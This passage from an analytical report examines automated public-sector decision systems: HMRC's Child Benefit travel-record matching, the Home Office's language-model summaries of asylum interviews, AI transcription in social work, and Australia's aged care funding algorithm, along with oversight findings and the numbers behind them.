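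- *s*, the share of ineligible claimants whom the match flags;
- *f*, the share of eligible claimants whom it flags by mistake.

The share of flags that are correct is then

(*p* × *s*) ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The pilot used a random sample, so it provides real values. The calculation assumes that HMRC's rulings were correct and that the match found every ineligible claimant. HMRC did not investigate the people who did not match, so it cannot know how many ineligible claimants the match missed. Under these assumptions, *s* is 1, and *p* is 2,245 out of 200,000, or about 1.1%. The match also flagged 1,938 of the other 197,755 people, so *f* is just under 1%. Although 99 out of every 100 eligible claimants were not flagged, 46% of the flags were wrong.

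This is because eligible claimants outnumber ineligible ones by almost 90 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of eligible claimants produces nearly as many flags as there are ineligible claimants. If only 500 of the 200,000 people had been ineligible, the same match would have flagged those 500 and about 1,955 eligible people. Four in five flags would have been wrong, even with the same error rate among eligible people.

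A second source helps if its mistakes have different causes. Suppose a check of payroll records clears 80% of the eligible people and mistakenly clears 5% of the ineligible ones.

| | Flags from the travel match | Flags left after the payroll check |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible people | 500 | 475 |
| Eligible people | 1,955 | 391 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 20% | 55% |

The agency misses 25 ineligible people and avoids bothering 1,564 eligible ones. This works because a ferry trip home has no effect on whether an employer reports someone's wages. A second set of airline data would be much less useful, because the ferry trip would be missing from both.

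The real PAYE check was weaker than the one in the example. In the pilot it cleared 27% of the eligible people whom the match had flagged, and the simplified version in the rollout cleared 38%. If HMRC had used the simplified version at the start, it would have suspended about 18,500 claimants instead of 23,794, so moving the check caused more than 5,000 needless suspensions. Even with the check at the start, roughly half of the people suspended would have been eligible.

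PAYE covers employees. The National Audit Office notes that it misses the self-employed. It also misses parents who stay at home with small children and have no wage. HMRC has tested or is reviewing several other sources, including tax returns, other benefit records, border entry data and credit reference data, but has not yet found one that reliably improves its assessment of where people live.

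Record matching can also be much less accurate for one group than for claimants as a whole. Marks reported that 744 of the 826 enquiries HMRC opened in Northern Ireland concerned people who were eligible, so 90% of the flags there were wrong. Officials had earlier put the number of enquiries at 346, a figure that Tomlinson (2026), a Treasury minister, gave to Parliament in *Child Benefit*.

Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which might have been too few to reveal the problem. But 140 cases are enough to reveal an error rate close to 90% if someone looks at the region separately. The pilot's PAYE check may have hidden the problem by clearing many of these people before HMRC contacted them.

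### What claimants had to prove

HMRC asked claimants for tickets for the return journey, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records from a doctor. The form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area had 14 pages and 73 questions, 27 of them about the claimant's partner. HMRC believes most claimants received this version, but it could not tell the National Audit Office how many.

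Under the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the EU, some people who move to a European country can keep their Child Benefit. The pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify these people, which is why it used a long form. But HMRC sent the form to everyone who had travelled to those countries, including families who had returned from a holiday, and it had not tested the form first.

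As in Robodebt, people had to disprove a conclusion that an agency had drawn from incomplete data. The woman from Belfast has no ticket for the drive home from Dublin. Someone who cancelled a trip has to show that they never took it, possibly several years later. Some claimants told reporters that the demands for bank and medical records were intrusive and that the sudden loss of income caused them hardship.

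These claimants could correct the record, unlike the South African applicants whose appeals could not include new evidence, and HMRC restored more than 14,000 payments. But HMRC had stopped their payments before hearing from them. An agency can select a claim for review, as in the Universal Credit test, without stopping the payment first.

HMRC said that the law lets it suspend payments when eligibility appears to be in question, and that it did the same in similar small exercises. In its assessment before the rollout, it expected eligible claimants to face only a small administrative burden. Suspending first stops an overpayment from growing, which helps because HMRC may struggle to recover money from someone who has left the country.

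HMRC could have given everyone a month's notice and kept about 97% of the £60 million it says the first rollout saved, even if it recovered none of the extra payments. At 2026-27 rates, another month of Child Benefit for 9,300 ineligible families would cost about £1.8 million if each had two children.

HMRC had settled about three-quarters of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It could not say how long families waited for their money on average. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC cited the low total as a sign that few claimants had a bad experience, but it offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress. The number of calls, more than 22,500 between August and February, is a better guide to how much trouble the exercise caused.

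### The relaunch

MPs criticised the rollout harshly, and in November 2025 Hillier called it "cavalier" (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*). The auditors criticised how HMRC had run the rollout but not its decision to try the data. *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Civil Service World, 2026) reports that they thought the department was right to look for innovative solutions, and they wrote in their investigation that the experience should not deter HMRC.

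Checking Child Benefit claims against travel records seems reasonable. Emigration is one of the main reasons for incorrect payments, and HMRC's earlier methods missed people who hadn't told any part of the department that they were leaving. Asking all 6.9 million families to confirm their eligibility every so often, the obvious alternative, would bother far more people than a match that flags about 2% of them.

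HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. Claimants now have at least a month to respond before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it decides whether to end the benefit. They send travel documents and bank statements as evidence, and since April they have been able to do so online. The first form is six pages long. HMRC sends a longer follow-up form only to people who may qualify under the withdrawal agreement.

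HMRC again checks PAYE records at the start, and the travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC also excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the parent's time abroad. At first it excluded all other travellers from Northern Ireland too, but it included them again in April because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to that in the rest of the UK. The fault was in the record of one route home, so HMRC needed to fix that record.

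Marks told the committee in his September letter that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, against 39% in the first rollout. He presented this as evidence that the exercise still finds many ineligible claims. The two figures are not yet comparable, because more than four-fifths of the new cases were still open. In the first rollout, eligible people tended to answer quickly, and the ineligible share rose from 8% in December to 41% in February.

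Marks also warned that the programme would save less than the £350 million the government had announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC wants to look for absences over a longer period. The plan would include safeguards against opening enquiries about trips that ended before the family claimed and against investigating people twice for the same reason. Older trips are harder for claimants to document, and a longer period makes frequent travellers more likely to have a return journey missing from the data.

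## Language models that summarise case files for officials and social workers

In the Australian and British benefit schemes, the record came from databases and the software applied a rule to it. A language model can also write the record by turning a long interview into a short account that an official reads before deciding. The official still makes the decision, but bases it on facts that the software has selected and phrased.

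The UK Home Office has used its Asylum Case Summarisation tool across the country since 27 April 2026 to summarise interview transcripts from asylum claims. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions about conditions in other countries and has been available to all asylum decision-makers since July 2025. The summarisation tool is more relevant to this section because it deals with what a particular person said.

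### From the interview to the decision

Three barristers set out the asylum process in Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which the digital rights group commissioned. With the summary added, it goes like this:

1. The applicant registers, gives biometric information and has a short screening interview.
2. In a longer interview, the applicant explains in detail why they fear going home. The Home Office usually records it and types it up. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the applicant can have a copy.
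3. The tool produces a short summary of the transcript, without references to the pages it draws on.
4. A decision-maker, who may never have met the applicant, uses the summary to get to grips with the case and then grants or refuses asylum.
5. A refused applicant can usually appeal to a judge.

An official who relies on a generated summary of a 50-page transcript may not have seen what the summary leaves out. If she took her own notes she would also leave things out, but she would at least have seen them.

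This also matters legally, because officials must consider every material fact. In a leading case that the barristers cite, Lord Justice Sedley wrote that "everything capable of having a bearing has to be given the weight" it is due.

### Omission, invention and changed emphasis

Suppose an applicant says that soldiers came to his shop twice, that he hid in the back room on the second visit while they took his brother away, and that he left the country that week. A summary could go wrong in three ways.

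| Error | What the official reads | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Soldiers visited the applicant's shop twice. He left the country that week. | The brother's arrest is missing. |
| Invention | Soldiers beat the applicant on their second visit. | He never said this. |
| Changed emphasis | The applicant was not arrested or hurt. Soldiers visited his shop twice and took his brother. He left that week. | Every sentence is true, but the account opens with a reason to doubt that he was in danger. |

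An official who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice an omission unless it is obvious, such as the lack of any reason for leaving. An invented detail is easier to catch if it conflicts with another document, for instance if the summary describes injuries that a doctor's letter doesn't mention. But an official who trusts the summary may decide that the applicant has changed his story, and asylum decisions depend heavily on whether officials believe the applicant.

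Changed emphasis is the hardest error to find in a summary, because someone could check each sentence against the transcript and find nothing wrong. To notice it, they would have to read the whole interview and form their own view of what mattered.

The barristers cite research from 2024 in which language models neglected the middle of long texts and struggled with subtext. Those results describe the models of that time. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, the writer Sam Illingworth (2026) reports testing four chatbots on health questions in October 2026 and finding that the errors had gone but the omissions remained. A small test on a different task is weak evidence about asylum interviews, but if the pattern holds, newer models will mostly eliminate the errors that officials had some chance of catching but will still leave things out.

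### What the pilot measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials of the summarisation tool in 2024. In May and June, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. The Home Office chose the two participating units because they were available, not because they were typical. Staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

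Users reported that reviewing transcripts took 23 minutes less on average, a reduction of 32%. Technical specialists judged 9% of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete. That 9% is for a 2024 language model that the evaluation does not name.

Only 26 users answered the survey after the first trial. Of these, 77% felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Critics often repeat that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be about six people if the figure comes from the same survey.

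The specialists read every summary before decision-makers saw it and removed the 9% they found faulty. This was a sensible way to protect applicants, but because decision-makers never received those summaries, the pilot could not show whether they would notice a bad one.

The finding on decision quality has the same limit. Quality assessors checked a sample of decisions and upheld similar proportions of those made with and without the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected quality, but it did not publish the sample size. The decisions made with the tool also relied on summaries that had already passed inspection. The barristers also object that nobody measured how well the summaries picked out the material facts.

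The Home Office also did not publish how many of the faulty summaries omitted information and how many contained false information. It acknowledged that the trial was too small to test for different effects on every group of applicants. To find out whether officials relied on the tool too much, it interviewed 11 of them, and none thought that the summary had influenced their decisions. People may not notice such influence, so the automation bias experiments discussed later measure what reviewers do.

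None of this shows that officials did better without the tool. ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom*, from a European network of refugee organisations, cites a National Audit Office finding that 42% of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025 had errors that were significant or worse. Neither tool was in general use then. A fair trial would compare the summaries with the notes officials make under normal time pressure.

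ECRE also cites a United Nations Refugee Agency study that traced many bad decisions to the interview, where staff failed to establish key facts or clear up inconsistencies. A summary of the case file cannot supply information that staff never asked for.

### How much time is left after checking

If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the original review time, officials took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without the tool and about 49 with it. The table adds the time needed to check the summary, assuming that a summary contains 20 statements, that finding and checking each one takes 30 seconds with a page reference and 90 seconds without, and that comparing the summary with a transcript the official has just read in full takes five minutes.

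| How the official works | Minutes per case | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 72 | – |
| Summary, as in the pilot | 49 | 23 |
| Summary, then checks each statement using page references | 59 | 13 |
| Summary, then checks each statement without page references | 79 | −7 |
| Reads the transcript as fully as before, then compares the summary | 77 | −5 |

Checking a summary using page references would take slightly less than half the time saved. This would catch statements that the transcript does not support, but not facts that the summary leaves out. Finding those requires reading the whole transcript, which would take up all the time saved. The Home Office left page references out of the pilot version to keep it simple and said it could revisit the decision.

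Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Norris, 2026, in *Asylum*). Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that officials do not have to check the summary against the original transcript. Both statements can be true, since an official can read the transcript without comparing it with the summary.

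The barristers doubt that the tool can save time if officials read the whole transcript, and they suspect that many don't. Illingworth similarly says that the 23 minutes saved came out of the time spent reviewing transcripts. But officials may still be reading everything, since people read a long document faster when they already know roughly what is in it, and some users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. The Home Office could settle this by recording how much of each transcript officials open and for how long.

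The backlog is the main argument for saving this time. At the end of 2024, 90,686 cases were awaiting an initial decision, and most applicants wait at least six months, according to Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*. The wait itself seriously harms people who cannot plan their lives until they get an answer.

But saving 23 minutes a case would free little staff time overall. By the end of September 2025, well before the summarisation tool's national launch, the backlog had fallen to 62,171 cases. Saving 23 minutes on each would free about 23,800 hours, roughly what 15 full-time officials work in a year.

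A mistake that leads to an appeal costs far more than the tool saves on a case. The barristers cite a press estimate that an asylum appeal costs about £4,000. If we assume an official's time costs £30 an hour, the tool saves £11.50 a case, and one extra appeal for every 350 cases would cancel that saving. If the summaries helped officials make fewer mistakes, the gain could be much larger than the time saved. So even on cost alone, the Home Office should care more about accuracy than speed.

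### Error rates since the rollout

The specialists no longer screen every summary. Between April and July 2026 they checked 203, of which 139 passed the first review and 45 (22%) failed. The published figures do not account for the other 19. Of the 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed, or 15% of the original 203.

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's view that both rates are significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. They are higher, but the pilot used a different marking scheme. Illingworth quotes the Home Office as saying that a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. The specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail for a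 low relevance score. A summary that omitted the brother's arrest could therefore pass if the specialists still found it useful for orientation.

The 15% is probably the safer figure because it comes from a second look, though it may still understate omissions. How the specialists chose the 203 is also uncertain.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* calculates that the Home Office checked just 0.3% of summaries, based on an estimate of about 70,000 cases in four months. The true number is probably much lower, because the tool started on 27 April and had run for only about three months by the end of July, and only about 100,000 people applied for asylum in the whole of 2025. If there were 20,000 summaries, the Home Office would still have checked only 1% of them.

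Officials can report a bad summary to a feedback inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15% of 20,000 summaries were unfit for use, about 3,000 bad ones reached officials. Some officials may have noticed a problem and ignored the summary without reporting it, while others may have noticed nothing. The reports don't show how often each happened, but the inbox clearly doesn't work as a way of finding errors.

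Open Rights Group also found that the average number of initial decisions a month had fallen by about 42% since April compared with the same period in 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect both figures, so they are not good evidence that the tool slows officials down. However, the promised speed is not yet visible in the totals.

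The group identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The Home Office has publicly described it only as a large language model, and Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) identifies it as GPT-4, released in 2023. Either way, the rates of 15% and 22% are for an old model in use in 2026. A model released in 2026 might do considerably better, but no one seems to have published a test of one on asylum interviews.

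### What applicants can find out

The applicant would spot the missing brother, but he does not see the summary. Illingworth reports that Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in an August 2026 letter that the Home Office does not specifically tell applicants when it has used AI on their cases. Applicants can get the recording and the transcript, and can correct the transcript, but that does not tell them what the official read.

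A refusal letter may repeat an invented fact, which the applicant can then dispute. An omission is harder to trace. The letter won't mention the brother, and the applicant cannot tell whether the official considered the arrest and dismissed it or never read about it. The right to an explanation, discussed later with credit scores, is of limited use if nobody knows there is a summary to ask about.

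Unlike the South African grant applicants, refused asylum seekers can appeal to a judge. ECRE reports that judges decided 14,117 appeals in 2025 and allowed 39.5% of them, although most appellants could not find a legal aid lawyer. But correction can come very late, because 104,400 appeals are waiting, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The tribunals have also trained judges to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot, a chat assistant, to summarise the evidence. Judges may not use it for analysis and remain responsible for their rulings, but an appeal could now start from a generated summary too.

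The barristers suggest showing applicants the summary before the decision. Applicants are the only people who can recognise all three kinds of error without rereading the transcript. Many would need a translation and some time to respond, but officials would have much less of the work to do.

They also suggest a tool that labels the transcript instead of rewriting it, for example by listing the paragraphs where an applicant describes torture. Such an index could still miss a paragraph, but the official would read the listed paragraphs in the applicant's own words.

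The opinion argues that the Home Office may be breaching data protection law if applicants cannot correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data, and that it may not be meeting its equality duties. Open Rights Group summarises the conclusion as "likely to be unlawful", while Doughty Street Chambers, where one of the opinion's authors practises, uses milder wording in the title of *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making at significant risk*. The opinion is a legal argument that a campaign group paid for, not a court ruling. No court challenge to the tools appears to have been reported by late October 2026.

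The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration may inspect the Home Office's tools. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reports that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspection topics. The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation, and that it will publish updated evaluations.

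### Social workers who were in the room

Social workers use similar tools to record conversations and draft notes or assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found them in use in 85 local authorities, according to the Christian charity CARE (2026). The institute published its study, *Scribe and Prejudice*, in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, the researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025.

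Almost all the social workers interviewed reported meaningful benefits from the tools, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. The institute's Imogen Parker argues that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care (Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*). A social worker who isn't taking notes can look at the person talking, and a full transcript can preserve details that she would forget when tired, before writing up her notes.

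The errors can be serious. CARE reports that some official records contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts. Such an invention could change how every later professional treats the person. Because the study is based on interviews, it can identify kinds of error but not how common they are, and it describes the tools of 2025.

Unlike the asylum official, the social worker was at the meeting that the draft summarises. If she reads the draft carefully while she still remembers the meeting, she can notice that it mentions suicide when nobody did. A colleague who takes over the case a year later can't make this check because they have only the file.

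It is less clear how carefully social workers check the output. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that they take full responsibility for the tools, but that their views vary significantly on how reliable the output is and what human review should involve. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, finds that councils' own assessments of the tools prioritise efficiency over outcomes for people. If a council measures the time saved but not the corrections made, it cannot tell which social workers check thoroughly and which approve the output without checking.

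Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people involved in public sector AI in the UK between June and August 2025. One described a social worker who used Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that it had "called out something completely different". The participant said that if she had not read the summary, the person might not have received the right care plan. In this account, she caught the error because she read the summary and could recognise that it was wrong. The account is second-hand and gives no details of the error or the version of Copilot, and it is only a single case.

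Other participants in the study argued for using AI. One thought that councils can monitor bias in a tool but not in a person's head. That is an advantage if councils do the monitoring, but participants told Lyu and colleagues that councils rarely discuss error rates, rework or near misses. One participant also reported that parents of children with special educational needs fear the plans "will start looking the same". This would be a change of emphasis across many files, which a social worker checking one plan at a time would be unlikely to notice.

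Refusing to approve any tool has its own risks. Participants described council staff secretly putting internal case notes into ChatGPT, and one said council traffic to ChatGPT came from well over a thousand users a month. With an approved tool, a council can at least keep the drafts and compare a sample with the recordings.

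## Australia's aged care assessment tool: assessors who cannot change the result

Since November 2025, Support at Home, Australia's national programme that pays for care in older people's own homes, has relied on a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. An algorithm then sets the funding, and the law gives the assessor no authority to change it.

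The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says the assessment tool is a rule-based process under the Aged Care Rules 2025, not AI, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site. The tool still produces automated decisions, even though a trained human asks the questions. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* describes it as a national digital system "designed to make decisions" about people's needs and eligibility.

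### From the interview to the funding level

An assessment goes like this:

1. The assessor asks about the person's physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs and enters the answers. The tool already contains some data from an earlier screening.
2. An algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels.
3. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the funding.
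4. The assessor prepares a support plan and can approve certain services, but only within the limits that the algorithms have set. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, a French account of the system, describes this remaining role.

Annual funding ranges from A$10,731 at the lowest level to A$78,106 at the highest, and being placed one level too low costs a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The average difference between levels is A$9,625. If home care costs A$100 an hour, that pays for a little under two hours a week, roughly enough for help with a shower on a few mornings.

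Weisenberger (2026) writes in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* that one in four people never meet their assessor because the assessment takes place by phone. An assessor on the phone can't see steep back steps or a pile of unopened letters. Egan (2026) reports in *Elderly couple conduct their own observations* that assessment organisations, which are outside contractors, turned to phone and video calls to clear their backlogs. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025.

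### Where the rules came from

The best way to build such a tool would be to assess many older people, record what care they turn out to need, and check whether that care works. The Hindustan Times article finds no public evidence that anyone did this for Support at Home. Instead, experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support they would need, and the designers built the algorithm from those estimates. At best, the algorithm reproduces what experts would have guessed from the same answers, so it cannot correct mistakes the experts shared.

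According to the article, errors also compound because the questionnaire combines 11 validated tools, each with its own error rate. How much they compound depends on how the algorithm combines the results. If a correct level required all 11 tools to be right, and each was right 95% of the time independently of the others, the level would be right only 57% of the time. If the algorithm adds up scores instead, some errors cancel out, and a small mistake changes the level only for people near the boundary between two levels.

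The algorithm may consistently assign less support than experts would, because it underestimates cognitive, safety and complex care needs. This would be more worrying because errors in one direction do not cancel out. Anyone with access to the tool could check by having experts assess a sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result.

The department cites 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and says that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25 informed changes to the classification algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Data on that scale can reveal confusing questions and show how many people would fall into each funding level, but not whether people manage on the level they receive, because nobody received Support at Home funding until November 2025.

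An assessment can also miss facts that matter. The Council of Elders' *Meeting Communique* (2026), from a group of older people who advise the government, lists limited access to clinical information among the tool's problems. SocialMag describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs. She faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Her case shows the risk that answers that are accurate on the day of the interview may be out of date well before the money arrives, though a single complaint doesn't measure how well the tool works.

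### How assessors lost the override

As late as May 2025, the department's guide allowed assessors to accept the tool's result or adjust it, HelloCare reports. When Support at Home started six months later, assessors could no longer adjust the result. The government removed that power against expert advice, according to the Hindustan Times article. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that the tool had become a prescriptive algorithm.

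The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* says the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the launch that assessors would not be able to override the result. It cites emails released under freedom of information. The petitioner has a personal interest, as their partner has a brain tumour and, they say, gets a fraction of the previous support after a reassessment. If the petition describes the emails accurately, the minister went ahead with the launch knowing that assessors could not override the result.

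This failure differs from Robodebt, where the department used a method that the law did not allow. Here the rules prevent assessors from changing the result, so a person who successfully challenges one assessment in law may gain little. To fix this, Parliament or the minister has to change the rules.

### What consistency is worth

The department says assessors cannot override the result because funding is limited and a standard process shares it out consistently and equitably. With overrides, two people in the same position can get different amounts because one has a more generous assessor or a more persistent relative. The Council of Elders, which is critical of the tool, notes that equity problems were common under the previous arrangements.

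Overrides also cost money. Moving someone up one level costs, on average, about 90% of a level 1 package, so for every ten people assessors move up, the same budget pays for about nine fewer level 1 packages. Assessors meet the person they are assessing but not the people in the queue, so they would probably raise levels more often than lower them. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for help at the level already approved for them, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

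The budget argument is weaker while money goes unspent. Head Topics reports that Rebekha Sharkie, a crossbench MP, told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. That would cover about 145,000 one-level increases for a year, at their average cost. Rae replied that providers had been slow to expand. If he is right, there is a shortage of care workers as well as money, and extra hours for one person may still mean fewer for another.

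Consistency has a cost of its own when people with the same answers have different needs. Suppose two women give identical answers. One is recovering from a hip operation and will need A$20,000 of care over the year. The other has a disease that is getting worse and will need A$40,000. Ignoring the fixed levels, the possible results look like this:

| Who sets the funding | Recovering woman | Woman with worsening disease | Average error |
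|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | A$30,000 | A$30,000 | A$10,000 |
| Assessor who misjudges need by A$5,000 | A$25,000 | A$35,000 | A$5,000 |
| Assessor who misjudges need by A$15,000 | A$35,000 | A$25,000 | A$15,000 |

Total spending is A$60,000 in every row. The tool gives both women the same amount, which is wrong for each of them. A good assessor halves the error, while a poor one gives more money to the woman who needs less.

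More generally, among people who give the same answers, let *s* be the typical gap between one person's need and the group average, and *e* the assessor's typical error in judging need. Assessors who set every result would be more accurate than a tool that funds everyone at the group average only if *e* is smaller than *s*. Assessors who step in only when a result looks badly wrong have an easier task. Nobody seems to have published either number for Support at Home, so neither the department nor its critics can show whether removing the override made funding more or less fair. The next section covers experiments in other fields that give some idea of how well reviewers use the power to override.

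The department also gets less consistency than it wanted. The algorithm always assigns the same level to the same answers, but two assessors may enter different answers for the same person. The Council of Elders found that inconsistent training led to different assessments. Poor training is also a reason to be careful about overrides, because an assessor who records answers badly may not judge the final level well either.

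An assessor who can't change the level the tool assigns can still change the answers that go into it. If a man says he can shower alone but takes forty minutes and has fallen twice, the assessor has some choice about how to record that. An assessor who expects the tool to assign too little support may choose the answer that leads to more. It isn't clear how often this happens. Auditors can examine an open override because it records who made it and why, but an exaggerated answer looks to them like any other.

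### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating complaints about the tool in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and wrote that a reasonable person would lack confidence that it was fair and consistent. He was much blunter than his office had been in 2017, when it examined Robodebt without addressing whether the scheme was lawful.

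He was equally critical of the department's legal work. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as writing that the department "may still not, understand key components of the legal framework it created". If the petition describes the emails correctly, officials did understand before the launch that assessors would be unable to override the tool.

Anderson found that public information did not adequately explain how the tool turns answers into results, and called it a "technological black box". EconoTimes reports that he found the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions. The department could have published its rules at any time, but setting up a monitoring body was a matter for the whole government.

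The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, almost a year after the launch and 20 days before the report. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. Trying to reproduce them is a good test because if a researcher enters a person's answers and gets a different level, either the published rules are incomplete or the software doesn't follow them.

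To challenge a level, a family needs both the rules and the answers the assessor entered. A daughter could then see that her father's level depended on an answer saying he manages his own medication, and point out that she sorts his pills every Sunday.

UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays The Guardian's coverage of the report, says Anderson found that the department did not make sure assessment organisations met the quality-control terms of their contracts, or check whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. He also found that the department's public statements gave the impression that earlier trials and consultations had tested the current tool, when they concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to SocialMag, he thought the department made too little use of complaints to find faults.

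Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, had warned in April in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry focused only on complaints would miss the central issue, the algorithm itself. The warning was partly right. Orange City Life reports that Anderson considered many outcomes inappropriate, but without clinical testing his view can't be turned into an error rate. His findings on law, transparency and supervision don't depend on knowing the error rate.

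The most important of the report's ten recommendations is to change the law so that the officials who make assessment decisions can substitute a different result when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Anderson also called for an independent evaluation of the algorithm, a comprehensive review of the assessment law and the rules behind the tool, clearer information about how to challenge a result, and stronger audits. The department "noted" the recommendation on substitution, without committing to act on it.

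### What review requests can and can't show

By April 2026, about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment under the new system. In July, Liao reported in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that review requests had risen nearly sixfold. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people deal with the aged care system, saw requests for information and advocacy rise by 50% in three months.

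The 800 requests came from about one in a hundred assessments. This estimate assumes that assessments continued at the 2024-25 rate of at least 200,000 a year, which would mean more than 83,000 in the first five months. The true share for Support at Home could be higher, since some assessments may have been for other services.

The other 99 were not necessarily satisfied. According to the Hindustan Times article, people often don't know the reasoning behind their level, and the process can be cumbersome and stressful. Many are frail, and some have dementia. The rise in requests is better evidence that dissatisfaction has grown, though publicity about the tool probably also increased requests.

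The share of reviews that succeed would be more informative than the number of requests, but only if the reasons were also given. A reviewer can correct an answer the assessor entered wrongly, which may change the level. But if the answers are right and the level is still unsuitable, a reviewer bound by the same rules will reach the same level. A low success rate would therefore be as hard to interpret as the South African one.

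### The government's answer and the Senate's

In July 2026 the government announced an escalation pathway, which lets assessors refer results they think are wrong to the department. Liao points out that this is not a full override. The department describes it as a process for complex cases, and Anderson doubted that it was enough. One advantage over letting each assessor decide is that a central team that sees all the referrals can notice when the same kind of patient is referred repeatedly. However, the pathway relies on the assessor to make the referral, and the older person has to wait for the answer.

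A further review route, for exceptional circumstances, is due to begin in January 2027. By then, someone the tool assessed badly in its first month will have spent 14 months on the wrong level. The restriction to exceptional circumstances could also exclude many people. If the algorithm routinely underestimates the needs of people with dementia, for example, their cases may not count as exceptional.

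The Senate has passed a bill to restore human decisions, but the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, according to *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*. The Senate had also referred the whole programme to its Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* inquiry in November 2025. The committee's interim report a year later made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that the committee wants clinicians to be able to override the algorithms.

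Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, argued after the Ombudsman's report that the government can't claim a qualified human is in control if the assessor can't override the result. She is right about individual decisions, though ministers and officials still control the rules. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, acknowledged that the system "isn't always getting it right".

An override would not solve the programme's other problems. The committee also wants a review of what people pay towards their care, which ranges from 5% to 80% of the cost, because the charges may put some people off using services. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits, higher prices and co-payments among the reasons the programme too often speeds up people's decline, so it is hard to say how much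 of the harm comes from the algorithm. The petition also cites more than 4,800 people who died while waiting for care in 2024-25, but that was before Support at Home began.

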